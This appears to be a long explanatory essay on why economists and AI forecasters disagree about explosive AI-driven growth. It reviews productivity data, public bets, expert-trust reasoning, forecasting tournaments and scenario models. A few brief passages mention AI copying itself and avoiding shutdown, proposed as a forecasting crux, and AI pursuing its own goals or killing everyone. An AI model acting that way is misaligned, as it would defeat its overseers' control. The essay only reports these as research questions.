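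AI's effects are easier to see in investment and prices. Companies have sharply increased their spending on data centers, which has driven up the price of memory chips and other equipment enough to raise overall inflation. Adoption is growing quickly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Despite the small effects so far, Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover any effects of that autumn's advances.

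Experiments on individual tasks give more encouraging results. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate in June that AI produces large but uneven gains in work such as customer support, software development and legal analysis. Inexperienced workers tend to benefit most. But the quality of people's work can fall when a task is beyond what the AI can do well or when they rely on it too much.

A large gain on one task adds little to the economy if few people use AI for it. Suppose workers use AI for 5.7% of their tasks, Todd's figure for the end of 2025, and it saves 30% of the time on those tasks. If those tasks take an average amount of time, the total saving is 0.3 × 5.7%, or about 1.7% of working hours. Total output would rise by less than that if some workers spent the saved time on breaks, or if other steps in the work delayed them.

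### Do the productivity figures support the skeptics?

An economist who expects AI to have a modest effect would have predicted a small effect by mid-2026, but most people who expect a large effect predicted that too. According to Todd, most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was quite possible, but also expected most of the economy to continue as normal for a while.

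National statistics are also too noisy to distinguish between the more cautious forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain over ten years implies about 0.2% in the three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, if the gain arrives evenly. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times as large and implies about 2.3%. Productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology, so even this difference is hard to detect over such a short period.

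The figures should therefore change few people's long-run forecasts by much. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2045. They think the chance of seeing only small effects by 2026 is 85% if the transformation is coming and 95% if it isn't. After seeing small effects, they should raise their probability of no transformation from 50% to about 53%.

A better argument for impact skeptics is that economic output did not respond even though AI advanced faster than nearly everyone expected. Someone told in 2022 that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within four years might well have expected unusually fast economic growth by then. They would have been wrong, which suggests that success on difficult intellectual problems is a poor predictor of economic effect.

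This argument has some force, but the strongest results are only weeks or months old, and firms have had almost no time to use the systems that produced them. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year, including revenue from abroad, equals only about 0.3% of US GDP. Revenue that small can grow extremely fast without much effect on total economic growth.

The record counts against forecasts that expected AI to affect the economy almost immediately. Epoch AI's GATE model, for instance, predicts 23% growth in 2027 on its default settings, but the data up to mid-2026 show no sign that such a boom is near. The record also modestly supports the claim that firms adopt new technology slowly. But it provides almost no evidence about how fast the economy would grow once they had adopted it, or about what would happen if machines could do physical work as well.

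Two public bets could provide clearer evidence. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll and Ho lose if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

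The bet between Caplan and Karnofsky runs to the end of 2044. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product in any year reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Growth of 5% a year would be a remarkable acceleration, but it would multiply output by only about 2.7, so Caplan would win. Both bets can be settled before the deadline only if the skeptics lose.

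## How can sound skepticism be told from a refusal to consider the premise?

Two people can give explosive growth the same low probability for opposite reasons. Suppose an impact skeptic sees a 50% chance that machines will be able to do nearly all human work by 2045, but only a 5% chance of explosive growth if they can. A capability skeptic sees only a 5% chance that machines will be able to do that work by then, but a 50% chance of explosive growth if they can. If explosive growth can't happen without such machines, both skeptics give it a 2.5% chance.

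They should respond very differently to new evidence. Progress in AI might convince both of them that the machines are 90% likely. Or a new study of growth might convince both that the machines, if they arrive, are 90% likely to cause explosive growth:

| | Chance of explosive growth at first | After the progress in AI | After the study of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact skeptic | 2.5% | 4.5% | 45% |
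| Capability skeptic | 2.5% | 45% | 4.5% |

A survey that asks only for the chance of explosive growth therefore misses most of what a skeptic believes. It also can't identify people who answer 2.5% because the idea sounds absurd, without having thought about either step. Neither kind of evidence is likely to change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that governments need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values.

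### Kulveit's charge

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accused economists who write about AGI of "assuming answers to questions you haven't asked". An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and Kulveit thinks the math is usually right but that the mistakes come from what economists leave out. In his view, economists take for granted in many of their models that AIs are tools, that people own all the capital and do all the consuming, and that someone enforces property rights.

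Any of these assumptions could fail. Economists judge an economy by what people consume, but an AI that owned capital could spend its income on its own goals, so output could rise sharply while people got none of it. A property right is often just a row in a database, and it has force only while a state can and will enforce it. An economist who assumes secure property also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that whoever holds power will protect human owners.

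Kulveit also objects to the way economists use comparative advantage, the principle that people can find work even if AI does everything better. Economists argue that an AI busy designing drugs can't also write advertisements, so someone will pay a person to write them. But the AI's owner could start another copy. If a copy that writes as well as a person costs 10 cents an hour to run, comparative advantage would still hold, but a person could earn no more than that for the same work, which is too little to live on.

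Some economists have asked these questions. In Restrepo's model of AGI, for example, wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Critics who agree that economists ignore the premise can still disagree about which economists do. Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids this mistake, but another critic chose a paper by Korinek and a co-author as an example of it, because wages collapse in the paper and society carries on as before.

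### Ten considerations at 60%

Kulveit supports the charge with a calculation. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten considerations, any of which could reverse it, and the standard view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten standard views are right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This is correct only if the ten considerations are independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that people will keep firm control of AI. If they do, each standard view is 90% likely to be right, and if they don't, each is 30% likely. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is now

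0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

which is nearly thirty times as high. Kulveit's considerations do seem to depend on one another in this way, since people who kept control of AI would probably also keep their property and the courts that protect it.

The 0.6% figure is also not the chance that the conclusion is true, because two mistakes can cancel out. If every mistaken view reversed a yes-or-no conclusion, the conclusion would still be right whenever the number of mistakes was even, which would happen about half the time. Kulveit could fairly say that such an analysis is no better than a coin toss, but that would be no reason to believe the opposite conclusion.

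Kulveit applies the argument to both skeptics and non-skeptics. He thinks the central assumptions behind Acemoglu's estimate have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding, compared with about 1 in 100 for those behind "Capital in the 22nd Century", the economist Philip Trammell's essay about who will own the wealth once machines do the work.

### In defense of narrow models

Economists can answer that every model leaves things out, and that a model with narrow, stated assumptions is legitimate. A growth model that assumes property rights can still show how much weak links would slow growth if those rights survived. Kulveit accepts this, but he objects when summaries and social media posts, which reach far more people than the paper, omit its assumptions. Acemoglu's 0.66%, for instance, is misleading if repeated without mentioning that it covers only ten years and a modest kind of AI.

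It is less clear how many assumptions an economist has to state. One reader told Kulveit that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, don't depend on whether AIs consume anything. The reader thought Trammell needed only a short disclaimer saying that AIs will do what people intend and that law and markets will survive.

Kulveit replied with the example of a rich donor who creates a foundation, run entirely by AIs, to advance science. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests everything it earns. The AIs do exactly what the donor asked and break no laws, yet the income never reaches a human. The short disclaimer therefore doesn't settle who gets the wealth, which is the subject of Trammell's essay. The disclaimer would be enough for a forecast of total output, because GDP includes what the foundation produces, regardless of who benefits.

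Economists also have theories about some of the things Kulveit accuses them of taking for granted. Harold Demsetz argued that property rights emerge when they are worth more than they cost to enforce. If AI makes it cheap to monitor property, his theory implies that there will be more property rights and that people will defend them more fiercely, but not who those owners will be. Kulveit's criticism is therefore fairer when applied to forecasts of wages and ownership than to forecasts of growth.

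### Choosing between experts

Most people can't check an economist's model or an AI researcher's forecast, so they have to decide whom to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

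Outsiders can't verify most of the claims in a technical argument, but they can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman counts it as some evidence that one expert knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. The evidence is weak, because a polished debater can look well informed, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a reply really answers the objection. An outsider who judged Smalley's exchange with Drexler this way could easily have chosen Drexler, who showed that his assemblers didn't need the fingers Smalley objected to. But Smalley's expectation that nobody would soon build an assembler has held up better.

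Agreement among experts is worth less than it appears if they aren't independent. Suppose an economist is three times as likely to reject a forecast of explosive growth if the forecast is false as if it is true. Someone who started with even odds should move to 3 to 1 against the forecast after hearing this economist reject it. In general,

new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

where *L*₁ is 3 in this example. *L*₂ measures how much more likely a second economist is to agree with the first if the forecast is false than if it is true. If the second economist would follow the first in either case, *L*₂ is 1 and the agreement adds nothing.

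Four more economists who reached the same view independently would raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Four who simply followed the first would leave them at 3 to 1. If each of the four had critically assessed the first economist's reasons, and *L* was 1.5 for each, the odds would be about 15 to 1. Economists criticize one another, but they also learn from the same textbooks and the same 150 years of steady growth. AI forecasters read the same reports and often depend on the same funders, so their agreement has the same weakness. Credentials don't solve the problem, because they mostly show that earlier experts approved of a person's training.

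Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Employees of AI companies have an obvious stake in optimistic forecasts. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because asking more of its members won't reveal it.

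Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person in 2000 couldn't judge a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see whether it was right. People can therefore learn to trust astronomers without learning astronomy. But a track record helps only if it covers the question in dispute. Caplan's perfect betting record, for example, was no guide to how well AI would do on his exams. Economists have a long record of forecasting ordinary growth, but nobody has a record of forecasting growth in an economy where machines do all the work.

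### Four questions for a critic

Goldman's reasoning about followers also applies to a single critic. The listener should ask whether the critic would have said the same thing if the forecast were true. Suppose an economist has a 97% chance of calling explosive growth absurd if it isn't coming and a 95% chance if it is. A listener who starts at even odds and hears the dismissal should become only about 50.5% confident that the growth isn't coming. If the chances were 90% and 30%, the listener should become 75% confident. Nobody can measure these chances, but four questions help to estimate them.

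One test is whether the critic answers conditional questions. An economist who can say how fast the economy would grow if machines did every job has separated doubts about whether machines could do so from doubts about the effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, mainly to make the forecasts useful to officials, but the answers also show what kind of skeptic someone is. A critic who disputes an early step, though, doesn't have to forecast the later ones.

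One test is whether the critic names a mechanism that would stop the forecast from coming true. Other people can measure a mechanism, such as weak links or slow adoption, and argue about its size, which they can't do with a feeling that things usually turn out normal. The test is a little unfair to critics who rely on a reference class. "Growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years" describes no mechanism, but it is evidence, and Caplan won many bets by reasoning this way.

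One test is whether critics can say what would change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests setting triggers in advance, such as AI finishing multiweek software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. Those triggers suit critics who doubt that AI will become so capable. Critics who doubt its economic impact should choose economic triggers, such as a sharp fall in the cost of robots or several years of rapid productivity growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) examines forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.1% to 30%. It traces them to three assumptions and argues that people can already test predictions from each.

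A final test is whether the critic knows the disputed subject. A growth economist is an expert on how cheap machine labor would affect output, but not on when anyone will build the machines. As Byrnes points out, an economist who treats it as obvious that AGI is far off is siding with some AI researchers against others on a technical question. Likewise, an AI researcher who is sure that firms will adopt new systems within months is taking a side on an economic question.

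### How past and present critics do

The four questions can be put to the critics in the historical cases and to today's economists:

| Critic | Answers the conditional question | Names a mechanism | Says what would change their mind | Knows the disputed subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on flight, 1903 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Rutherford on nuclear energy, 1933 | No | Yes | Reports differ | Yes | Wrong |
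| Jeffreys on continental drift | No | Yes | No | Partly | Wrong |
| Rajan's critics, 2005 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Automation commission, 1966 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Right |
| Cold fusion panel, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Smalley on assemblers | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Right so far |
| Specialists on reversing aging, 2005 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Right so far |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | No | Yes | Partly | Growth, not AI | Open |
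| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growth, not AI | Open |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Yes, for 15 years | Yes | Yes | Growth, not AI | Open |
| Economists who assume AI is always a tool | No | No | No | Growth, not AI | Open |

Many of these entries are debatable. Newcomb gets a yes for the conditional question because he argued that a machine that managed to fly still couldn't land safely. He gets a yes for the next two because he gave a reason and said a new discovery could prove him wrong. The last row relies on one professor's description of colleagues.

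The questions don't separate the critics who were right from those who were wrong very well. All four critics who were wrong named a mechanism, while one of the four who were right did not. Newcomb did well on three questions but was badly wrong. The specialists on aging told de Grey that his idea commanded no respect, offered little explanation, and have been right for twenty years. Eight famous cases are too few for precise measurement, but they show that good reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct forecast.

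The answers are more useful for finding out why a critic might be wrong. Anyone who read Newcomb's article could check his claim about landing against Lilienthal's glides, but Kelvin's remark that he had no faith in flight offered nothing to check. The 1966 commission was right about jobs, but it never considered what would happen if machines could do every job, so its report can't help anyone decide whether its conclusion still applies.

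If a critic does badly on all four questions, the listener should largely ignore the dismissal and judge the forecast by how often similar claims come true. The forecast may still be very unlikely, because a poor dismissal is not evidence for it.

Today's economists who do best on the questions are also the most careful about what they deny. Jones and Tonetti's model allows growth to explode slowly, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Neither pair offers much support for the view that explosive growth will never happen.

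### When refusing the premise is reasonable

Cold fusion is a hard case for these questions because its critics rejected the premise and were right. The 1989 panel's skepticism was sound because the panel considered the premise before rejecting it, by working out how much radiation fusion would have produced along with the heat. The panel did not estimate what cheap fusion would do to oil prices, and did not need to, because it was disputing whether fusion had occurred at all.

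The harder case is a physicist who has ignored every report of cold fusion since then. He or she would fail the first three questions, yet has been right for more than thirty years. But the physicist can rely on other people's work. The 1989 panel, the 2004 reviewers and the Google-funded team all investigated the effect, and none of them found convincing evidence of it. Refusing to consider a premise is reasonable if competent people have examined it and the evidence has not improved since.

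Economists who refuse to consider AGI don't have this excuse. The closest thing to the cold fusion panel was Lighthill's 1973 review of AI, which was right about the methods of its time. Cold fusion's supporters had failed to make their effect larger or more reliable after more than a decade, whereas AI has gone from solving only small puzzles to helping mathematicians prove new theorems. The doubts of the 1970s were based on different machines. An economist can still doubt that AI will master physical work or open-ended research, but needs recent evidence.

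### Is 3.5% growth a judgment or a refusal?

People can answer a conditional question without accepting its condition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, only one percentage point more than without it. Someone who expects such machines to transform the economy could see this as a refusal to imagine them.

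The economists' forecasts seem to reflect judgment rather than a refusal to consider the premise. Their forecasts rose and became much less certain as the AI they were asked to imagine became more capable. They also gave reasons, mainly that firms take decades to reorganize around a new technology. One economist considered extreme outcomes that a median doesn't show, giving 20% growth as a best case and total collapse as a worst case.

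The scenario's wording also makes a low growth forecast easier to defend. It counts a task as achieved once AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. A machine that costs as much as the worker it replaces saves the employer nothing, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly it becomes cheaper, which the scenario doesn't specify. But the scenario also includes AI systems that do years of research in months or even days. Anyone who accepts that and still expects 3.5% growth needs to explain what would hold the economy back.

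The choice of dates in a forecasting question matters too. One economist expected growth to be fastest while firms were adopting AI and to slow again afterward. Suppose the economy grows 15% a year from 2035 to 2044 and then slows to 3.5%. It would quadruple in those ten years, but someone who expected this would answer "3.5%" when asked about annual growth in the late 2040s. Asking how large the economy would be in 2050 would have revealed the boom.

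Some respondents also seem to have changed the premise. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the scenario usually imagined slower progress in robotics than it described. Slow progress in robotics is a weak link, so assuming it would lower the growth forecast. One respondent compared the effect of rapid AI progress on growth to that of the spread of personal computers, a far smaller change than the scenario described. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled answers toward those rates.

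This also affects Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree more about AI's effects than about how fast it will improve. If two economists imagine different machines when they read the same scenario, some of their disagreement about growth is disagreement about capability. The researchers think the problem is small because the written explanations were fairly consistent. Still, some respondents who seem to doubt AI's impact may instead doubt its capabilities, and may never have fully accepted the scenario.

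A forecaster can expect low growth without refusing to consider the premise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. His growth forecast is close to Moll and Imas's, but he has clearly considered the premise.

The median of 3.5% probably reflects judgment, mixed with some answers to an easier question. Interviewers could separate the two by asking again under a different condition, for example that the machines cost a tenth as much as workers and that firms finish adopting them by 2040. An economist who had expected slow growth because of high costs or slow adoption should then give a much higher figure for the years before 2040, or name something else that would hold growth down. An economist who repeats 3.5% without a new reason has not been using the premise.

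## Do debates with economists improve anyone's forecasts?

Since 2021, people who expect explosive growth have argued with economists and other skeptics in written reviews, a magazine dialogue, a forecasting tournament and a two-month exercise meant to find out why they disagree. Hardly anyone changed their probabilities much. But some exchanges improved the arguments, and at least one economist came to see the question differently.

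Agreement alone wouldn't show that anyone's forecast had improved, since two people can talk each other into a mistake. Nobody can fully score a forecast about growth before 2100 until that year, unless growth explodes first. For now we can only ask whether people changed their forecasts, and whether they had good reasons.

### The reviews of Davidson's report

The sharpest review of Davidson's 2021 report came from Benjamin Jones (not Chad Jones, who developed the weak-link model). Davidson had argued that a tenfold rise in annual growth, from 3% to 30%, would have a precedent because growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones replied that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which is poorly known. If early growth was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning makes 300% growth plausible. If early growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case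 growth has risen by only about three percentage points, so the 27-point rise from 3% to 30% would have no precedent.

He also tried to picture 30% annual growth, which he estimated would make people 1,000 times richer after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). Americans today have about 100 times the income a person needs to avoid starving. The economy would therefore have to repeat all the progress in human history several times over in that time, while the owners of outdated factories and skills tried to stop it.

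Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he was less inclined to rely on it. But he imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other answers, as Benjamin Jones did, that it has only ever risen by about 0.3 points. The second economist would have been badly wrong. The example is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it sounds crazy, which is all Davidson claimed for it.

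Davidson's other reply was weaker. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people spend more than $1 million. If AI let everyone live like them within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year, and he thought this would not need much new infrastructure. But rich people spend a lot on large houses, good locations and other people's time, which would be hard to supply to eight billion people.

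Benjamin Jones had called 30% growth very unlikely without giving a number, so we can't measure whether the reply changed his view. Assuming AI that could replace people in every task, another reviewer put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity but about zero for output, partly because people who were getting rich so quickly would work much less. Davidson objected that billions of poor people would still want more goods. The reviewer accepted this as a good counterargument and conceded that demand might not limit growth for another 100 years, so weak demand was no longer a reason to rule out explosive growth this century.

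Davidson made a change too. The same reviewer had complained that the report treated explosive growth as the default, and Davidson rewrote the abstract.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

Clancy and Besiroglu began their debate in *The Great Inflection?* (2023) by agreeing to assume AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

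They also agreed that explosive growth would probably require machines to take over tasks much faster than in the past, or to take over all of them. Clancy explained why ordinary automation isn't enough. Suppose that each year discoveries get harder, so that every research task needs 1% more hours, while machines take over 1% of the tasks. The researchers replaced by machines move to the remaining tasks and supply the extra hours. Growth stays at 2% a year for as long as this continues.

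This left them disagreeing mainly about speed. Besiroglu thought AI could take over many tasks at once, because companies can improve it by buying more computing power and use it without redesigning everything around it. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as the time crops take to grow, licensing requirements for plumbers and lawyers, and audiences' liking for human performers. He thought these obstacles would together prevent explosive growth, even though no single one would.

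Clancy and Besiroglu made some progress on individual obstacles. Clancy said research takes time because scientists have to try something, see what happens and try again. Besiroglu answered that a rich enough economy could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year. Clancy called this and similar replies speculative, and neither had data that could settle the matter.

They also disagreed about how much anyone can learn from models. Clancy did not trust growth models so far outside the conditions economists built them for. He added that if reasoning can't reveal much about an unfamiliar future, a machine that reasons far better than people may also change the world less than its admirers expect. Besiroglu thought the models and the history of growth together justified a probability between 25% and 75%. This range includes his initial 65% but not Clancy's estimate.

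### The tournament and its sequel

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded people's forecasts before and after they argued. One question asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) gives the median answers:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
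| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on the long-run dangers that were the tournament's main subject. Participants had good reason to listen to one another, because part of their reward depended on predicting the other group's forecasts. The experts' median was five times the superforecasters' at the start and ten times at the end.

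Some readers suspected that the participants had spent too little time on AI, since they had dozens of other questions to answer. The organizers therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of the participants were skeptics, including nine superforecasters. The other 11 were experts worried about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

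Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The project is therefore only indirect evidence about disputes over growth. Its skeptics were also mostly skilled general forecasters rather than economists.

The organizers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, and totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours. The median was 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the worried group. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's views. The skeptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned outside experts.

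The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Both sides also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

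Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after people came. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

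Participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be a strong crux, so a few years of GDP figures would probably not have brought the two sides together.

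The skeptics' very low forecasts made large expected changes impossible. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently put more than a 10% chance on later raising that forecast to 1%. Since 10% of 1% is 0.1%, anything higher would mean today's forecast should already be above 0.1%.

The worried group may have relied on theory only because of the claim they had to defend. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that a skeptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. Their case will naturally be longer and more theoretical. Another commenter thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of good predictions, it is probably not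 good enough. That is a fair point, but superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, so their judgment about AI deserves less deference than their record on other subjects would suggest.

Researchers in other fields seem to get more out of adversarial collaboration. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those researchers could run studies together, whereas nobody can run an experiment on the economy of 2100.

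### Are the arguments just weak?

In August 2026, Asterisk published an unsigned essay on why the two sides can't agree. Its writer, a skeptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 dialogue, is probably Clancy. The writer argues that people haven't changed their minds because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, and that people should stay close to their priors when evidence is weak. The writer thinks these priors come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

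The essay's main example is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which can produce either runaway growth or business as usual, depending on its assumptions. Someone who doesn't know which assumptions are right will learn little from it about which future to expect. The writer admits that the explanation is circular if a "weak" argument just means one that fails to persuade.

Suppose an AI expert and a superforecaster start with the tournament's probabilities of explosive growth, 25% and 5%, which are odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 19. They then see evidence that both consider ten times more likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. Their odds become 10 to 3 and 10 to 19, so their probabilities rise to 77% and 34%, and the gap between them more than doubles from 20 percentage points. Evidence a thousand times more likely if explosive growth is coming would instead take them to 99.7% and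 98%. Arguments can therefore be strong even if the two sides don't converge, but it is a sign of weak arguments if neither side's forecast moves.

The AI experts' median didn't move, which fits the essay's explanation. But the superforecasters' median fell by half, as if they had heard evidence about twice as likely in a world without explosive growth as in one with it. If the AI experts had read the same arguments and given them the same weight, their median should have dropped from 25% to about 14%. Medians can hide a lot of individual movement, and people may not all have read the same things. Still, the two groups seem to have differed in how much weight they thought the arguments deserved, as well as in their initial forecasts. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, which suggests the same.

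Other writers are more hopeful about debate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, and AI Frontiers attributes it to three assumptions that people can already test. In the adversarial collaboration, however, participants understood each other and still disagreed, which is some evidence that the dispute is more than a misunderstanding that careful discussion could clear up. Testing the assumptions seems more promising, since it would give both sides new information.

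### An economist who changed his mind

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, changed his view. He had spent two years on the economics of AI and had read or skimmed many arguments for explosive growth, but he writes that he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can, including physical work. When he did, he concluded that such machines might arrive, and that if so, their effects would be unprecedented in human history.

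He starts with a simple calculation. Suppose there are 100 million AI workers, each as capable as a person, and their number doubles every year until they make up nearly the whole workforce. In a standard model in which labor earns two-thirds of all income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

The calculation gives growth of 59% a year, before counting any new machines or inventions. Cunningham's draft puts growth at a third a year, which is too low for the model he uses, but either rate would be explosive growth. The calculation assumes that firms can afford to keep doubling their AI workers, so it doesn't answer economists who think the money would run out.

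Cunningham also considers the objection that firms adopt new technology slowly. Suppose that each year the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. If potential output doubles every year, the gap soon grows so large that closing 3.5% of it each year more than doubles actual output within about five years. But this assumes that firms adopt faster in absolute terms as they fall further behind. If firms can reorganize only so much in a year, growth would be much slower.

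Cunningham says he is going over well-trodden ground. If the arguments are weak, they probably moved him because he had no firm view to overcome. He had thought about AI that does some tasks, but not about AI that does all of them, so he was forming a conditional forecast for the first time. Debate may help most with people who haven't yet considered the premise, but few of them would volunteer for an 80-hour exercise on AI. This is only one person's account, and Cunningham says he would be very happy to be talked out of his new opinions.

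His new view also changed what he disagrees with other economists about. He reasons that if AI can replace people in every task, no human bottleneck is left. He concludes that economists who expect bottlenecks to keep growth modest must think such AI is decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident. AI researchers can help answer that question but have little to add to a dispute about elasticities.

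### Scenarios that economists helped to revise

By June 2025 Potlogea and Ho saw "no sign of convergence" in the debate, and they presented GATE as a way to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues made another attempt, with a model that turns a few assumptions about AI into three scenarios for the US economy in 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
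|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes, which is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but nearly 18% of the workers who started in office and professional jobs are unemployed, and total labor income is almost the same as without AI.

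Economists from several sides of the debate, including Acemoglu, Moll, Restrepo, Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Cunningham, commented on a draft, and their comments changed the model. *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page from Anthropic, the AI company that employs the research team, gives two examples. Several reviewers said that AI might raise the returns to owning capital, and several said that wages might diverge between the jobs AI affects most and the rest. The model now includes both effects.

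Not all the reviewers accepted the result, and Anthropic had not asked them to endorse it. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The 15% figure is easy to misread as a forecast, especially because Chad Jones, best known in this debate for arguing that weak links will slow growth, is a coauthor. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and say only that nobody can rule out any of them on today's evidence. Nothing in the paper suggests that Jones has changed his mind.

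The scenarios are most useful for locating a disagreement. An economist who finds 15% growth absurd can say which row of the table is wrong and by how much, and others can check in a few years. Korinek and colleagues tried this with 10,980 American adults. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs, then used the model to calculate growth. The median result was 5.3% a year in 2030. Asking economists and AI forecasters the same questions would show which of these assumptions they disagree on.

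### What the Moll bet reveals

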